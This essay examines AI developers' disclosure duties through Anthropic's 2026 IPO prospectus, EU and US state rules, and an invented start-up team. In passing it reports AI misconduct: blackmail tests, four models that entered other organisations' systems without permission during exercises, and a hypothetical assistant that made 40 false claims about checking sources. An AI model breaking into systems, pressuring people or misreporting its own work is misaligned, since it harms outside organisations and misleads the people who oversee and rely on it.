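Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It published the public version on 26 October, so officials could study the company's account of its risks for nearly five months before investors could. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion.

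The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing fills 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX's list fills 38, according to the Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, published by Boston 25 News. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that improve too quickly for its safety measures to keep up. It also wrote that it may not fully understand how its own models work, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. The damages from a catastrophe might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

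Much of what the filing describes was already known. Anthropic had published its blackmail tests long before. The filing also describes four models that entered other organisations' systems without permission during exercises lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic blamed a wrongly configured test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency had already reported in July that the company had disclosed break-ins at three organisations.

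The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its $33.24 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Anthropic continues to earn money from these customers while it investigates, and it warned that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue.

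A safety paper or system card would not normally include such a figure. The figure shows that enforcement has a cost, which outsiders could previously only assume, but it does not measure dangerous misuse, because the customers may have broken commercial terms rather than safety rules.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. In October it had received a formal demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, for information about product safety and other matters. These facts help outsiders judge the pressures on the company, but not how a model behaves.

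A prospectus is not a substitute for peer review. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff read the draft and can ask for changes but do not repeat the company's tests.

The length of Anthropic's list of risks is also weak evidence of candour. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes that companies commonly list a great many risks. A long list helps to protect them from lawsuits. Companies also want to sell the shares, so they have a reason to sound reassuring. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats making models behave as intended as a mostly routine problem, and plays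 down the danger. A reader could read all 93 pages and still misjudge which risks the company takes most seriously.

### The invented team at three stages

Suppose the four researchers whose assistant made 40 false claims about checking its sources start out at a university. They then launch a start-up that trains its own general-purpose model with 10^24 operations and has sales of $5 million. Years later, the company trains models with more than 10^26 operations and earns $800 million a year.

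| | University laboratory | Small start-up | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excluded | Documentation for officials on request; a public summary of training data | Also a safety report, under the code, and serious incidents to the AI Office |
| California and New York | Nothing, below the threshold | Nothing, below the threshold | A public plan and risk summaries; incidents to officials |
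| American securities law | Nothing | No fraud on private investors, but no public prospectus | Material risks in a prospectus, if it sells shares to the public |
| Peer review | If the team submits a paper | Only if the company chooses | Only if the company chooses |
| Must it publish the 40 false claims? | No | No | Probably not |

The start-up has duties in Europe because it trains its own general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, if it adapted another company's model, it would normally become the provider only if the adaptation took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Either way, the start-up would not have to publish the deception test.

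Even the large developer could probably keep the test from the public. A false claim about a source falls far short of a catastrophe under California's definition, and it would be material to investors only if it threatened sales or led to lawsuits. The company might include the test in its European safety report, since the code requires developers to consider the loss of human control over a model, but that report goes to officials rather than the public.

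The team's method could also bring a model below the California and New York thresholds without making it less capable. A model that would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations with ordinary training would need only 0.8 × 10^26 with the new method, which saves a third. It would still be well above the European threshold. California's Department of Technology has to consider each year whether its definitions need updating, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. But if companies keep their savings in computing power secret, officials will find it harder to tell where the threshold should be.

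### The gap in the middle

The university team has no legal duty to publish, but its members' careers depend on papers, and referees may ask about weaknesses. The large developer must answer to officials and perhaps shareholders. The start-up faces neither kind of pressure. It can sell the assistant to thousands of people without submitting a paper, and the state laws do not cover it. Its duties under European law mostly concern design.

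Other laws still apply to a company that sells an AI assistant. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, so the company cannot falsely advertise that the assistant always checks its sources, and a customer's contract may demand test results. The company may also be liable for harm. For products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, a revised European directive treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for injuries and some other damage caused by defects, even if the maker was careful. Courts can order the company to hand over evidence, but only after someone who has been harmed suspects the product and sues. In the United States, liability depends largely on state law, and courts are still working out how far product rules apply to chatbots.

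### Whether small firms should be exempt

The main argument for exempting smaller companies is cost. If a full set of safety reports costs $250,000 a year, that is 5% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $5 million but 0.03% for a company with sales of $800 million, so the duty could protect large companies from new competitors. The most dangerous abilities also tend to appear first in the largest models, and a start-up that builds on one of these models can refer to the developer's reports. California's legislature gave similar reasons in the findings of SB 53, saying it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

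In the same findings, the legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. Size is also a poor guide to ordinary harm. The companies that claim to detect disease from a person's voice need far fewer than 10^26 operations, yet a wrong result could lead someone to miss treatment. Medical device rules may cover some of these companies, but no equivalent rules cover small firms that sell legal or financial assistants.

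The exemption could be narrowed without making start-ups file the full set of reports. A start-up could be required to publish a page on the serious faults it already knows about and to report any serious injury its product causes. The invented team would have to copy out a result it already has. In economic theory, a duty to disclose can discourage testing, so the rule might also need to require a few basic tests for products that people rely on for medical, legal or financial advice. Choosing those tests would be difficult, and the rule should probably start with a small number of uses.

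### Whether the duties have changed disclosure

There is little evidence so far on whether SB 53 has increased disclosure. The largest developers were already publishing safety plans and system cards before the law, which accepts a system card as compliance if it contains the required information. A 2026 system card could therefore comply without including any information that a 2025 card would have left out.

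In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing its model card. California now requires large developers to publish risk summaries for models above its threshold no later than their release. Calling a release experimental would probably not exempt it, since the law exempts access only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

The European duties began four months before the December 2025 transparency index, which found that training data was still among the subjects companies disclosed least. This suggests that the public summaries had not quickly changed general practice, but it was an early test because models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply and the Commission could not fine providers until August 2026.

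Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence that a legal duty can make a company disclose new information, because Anthropic had to produce the prospectus to sell shares to the public. But it is one document from a company that was already more willing than most to publish unwelcome findings.

A stronger test would check whether the same companies' system cards reported more bad results after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 than before. Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million threshold would help rule out other causes, although there may be too few of them. California's annual incident summaries will be of limited use because they will not name the developers, so readers might not learn whether several incidents came from one company or from several.
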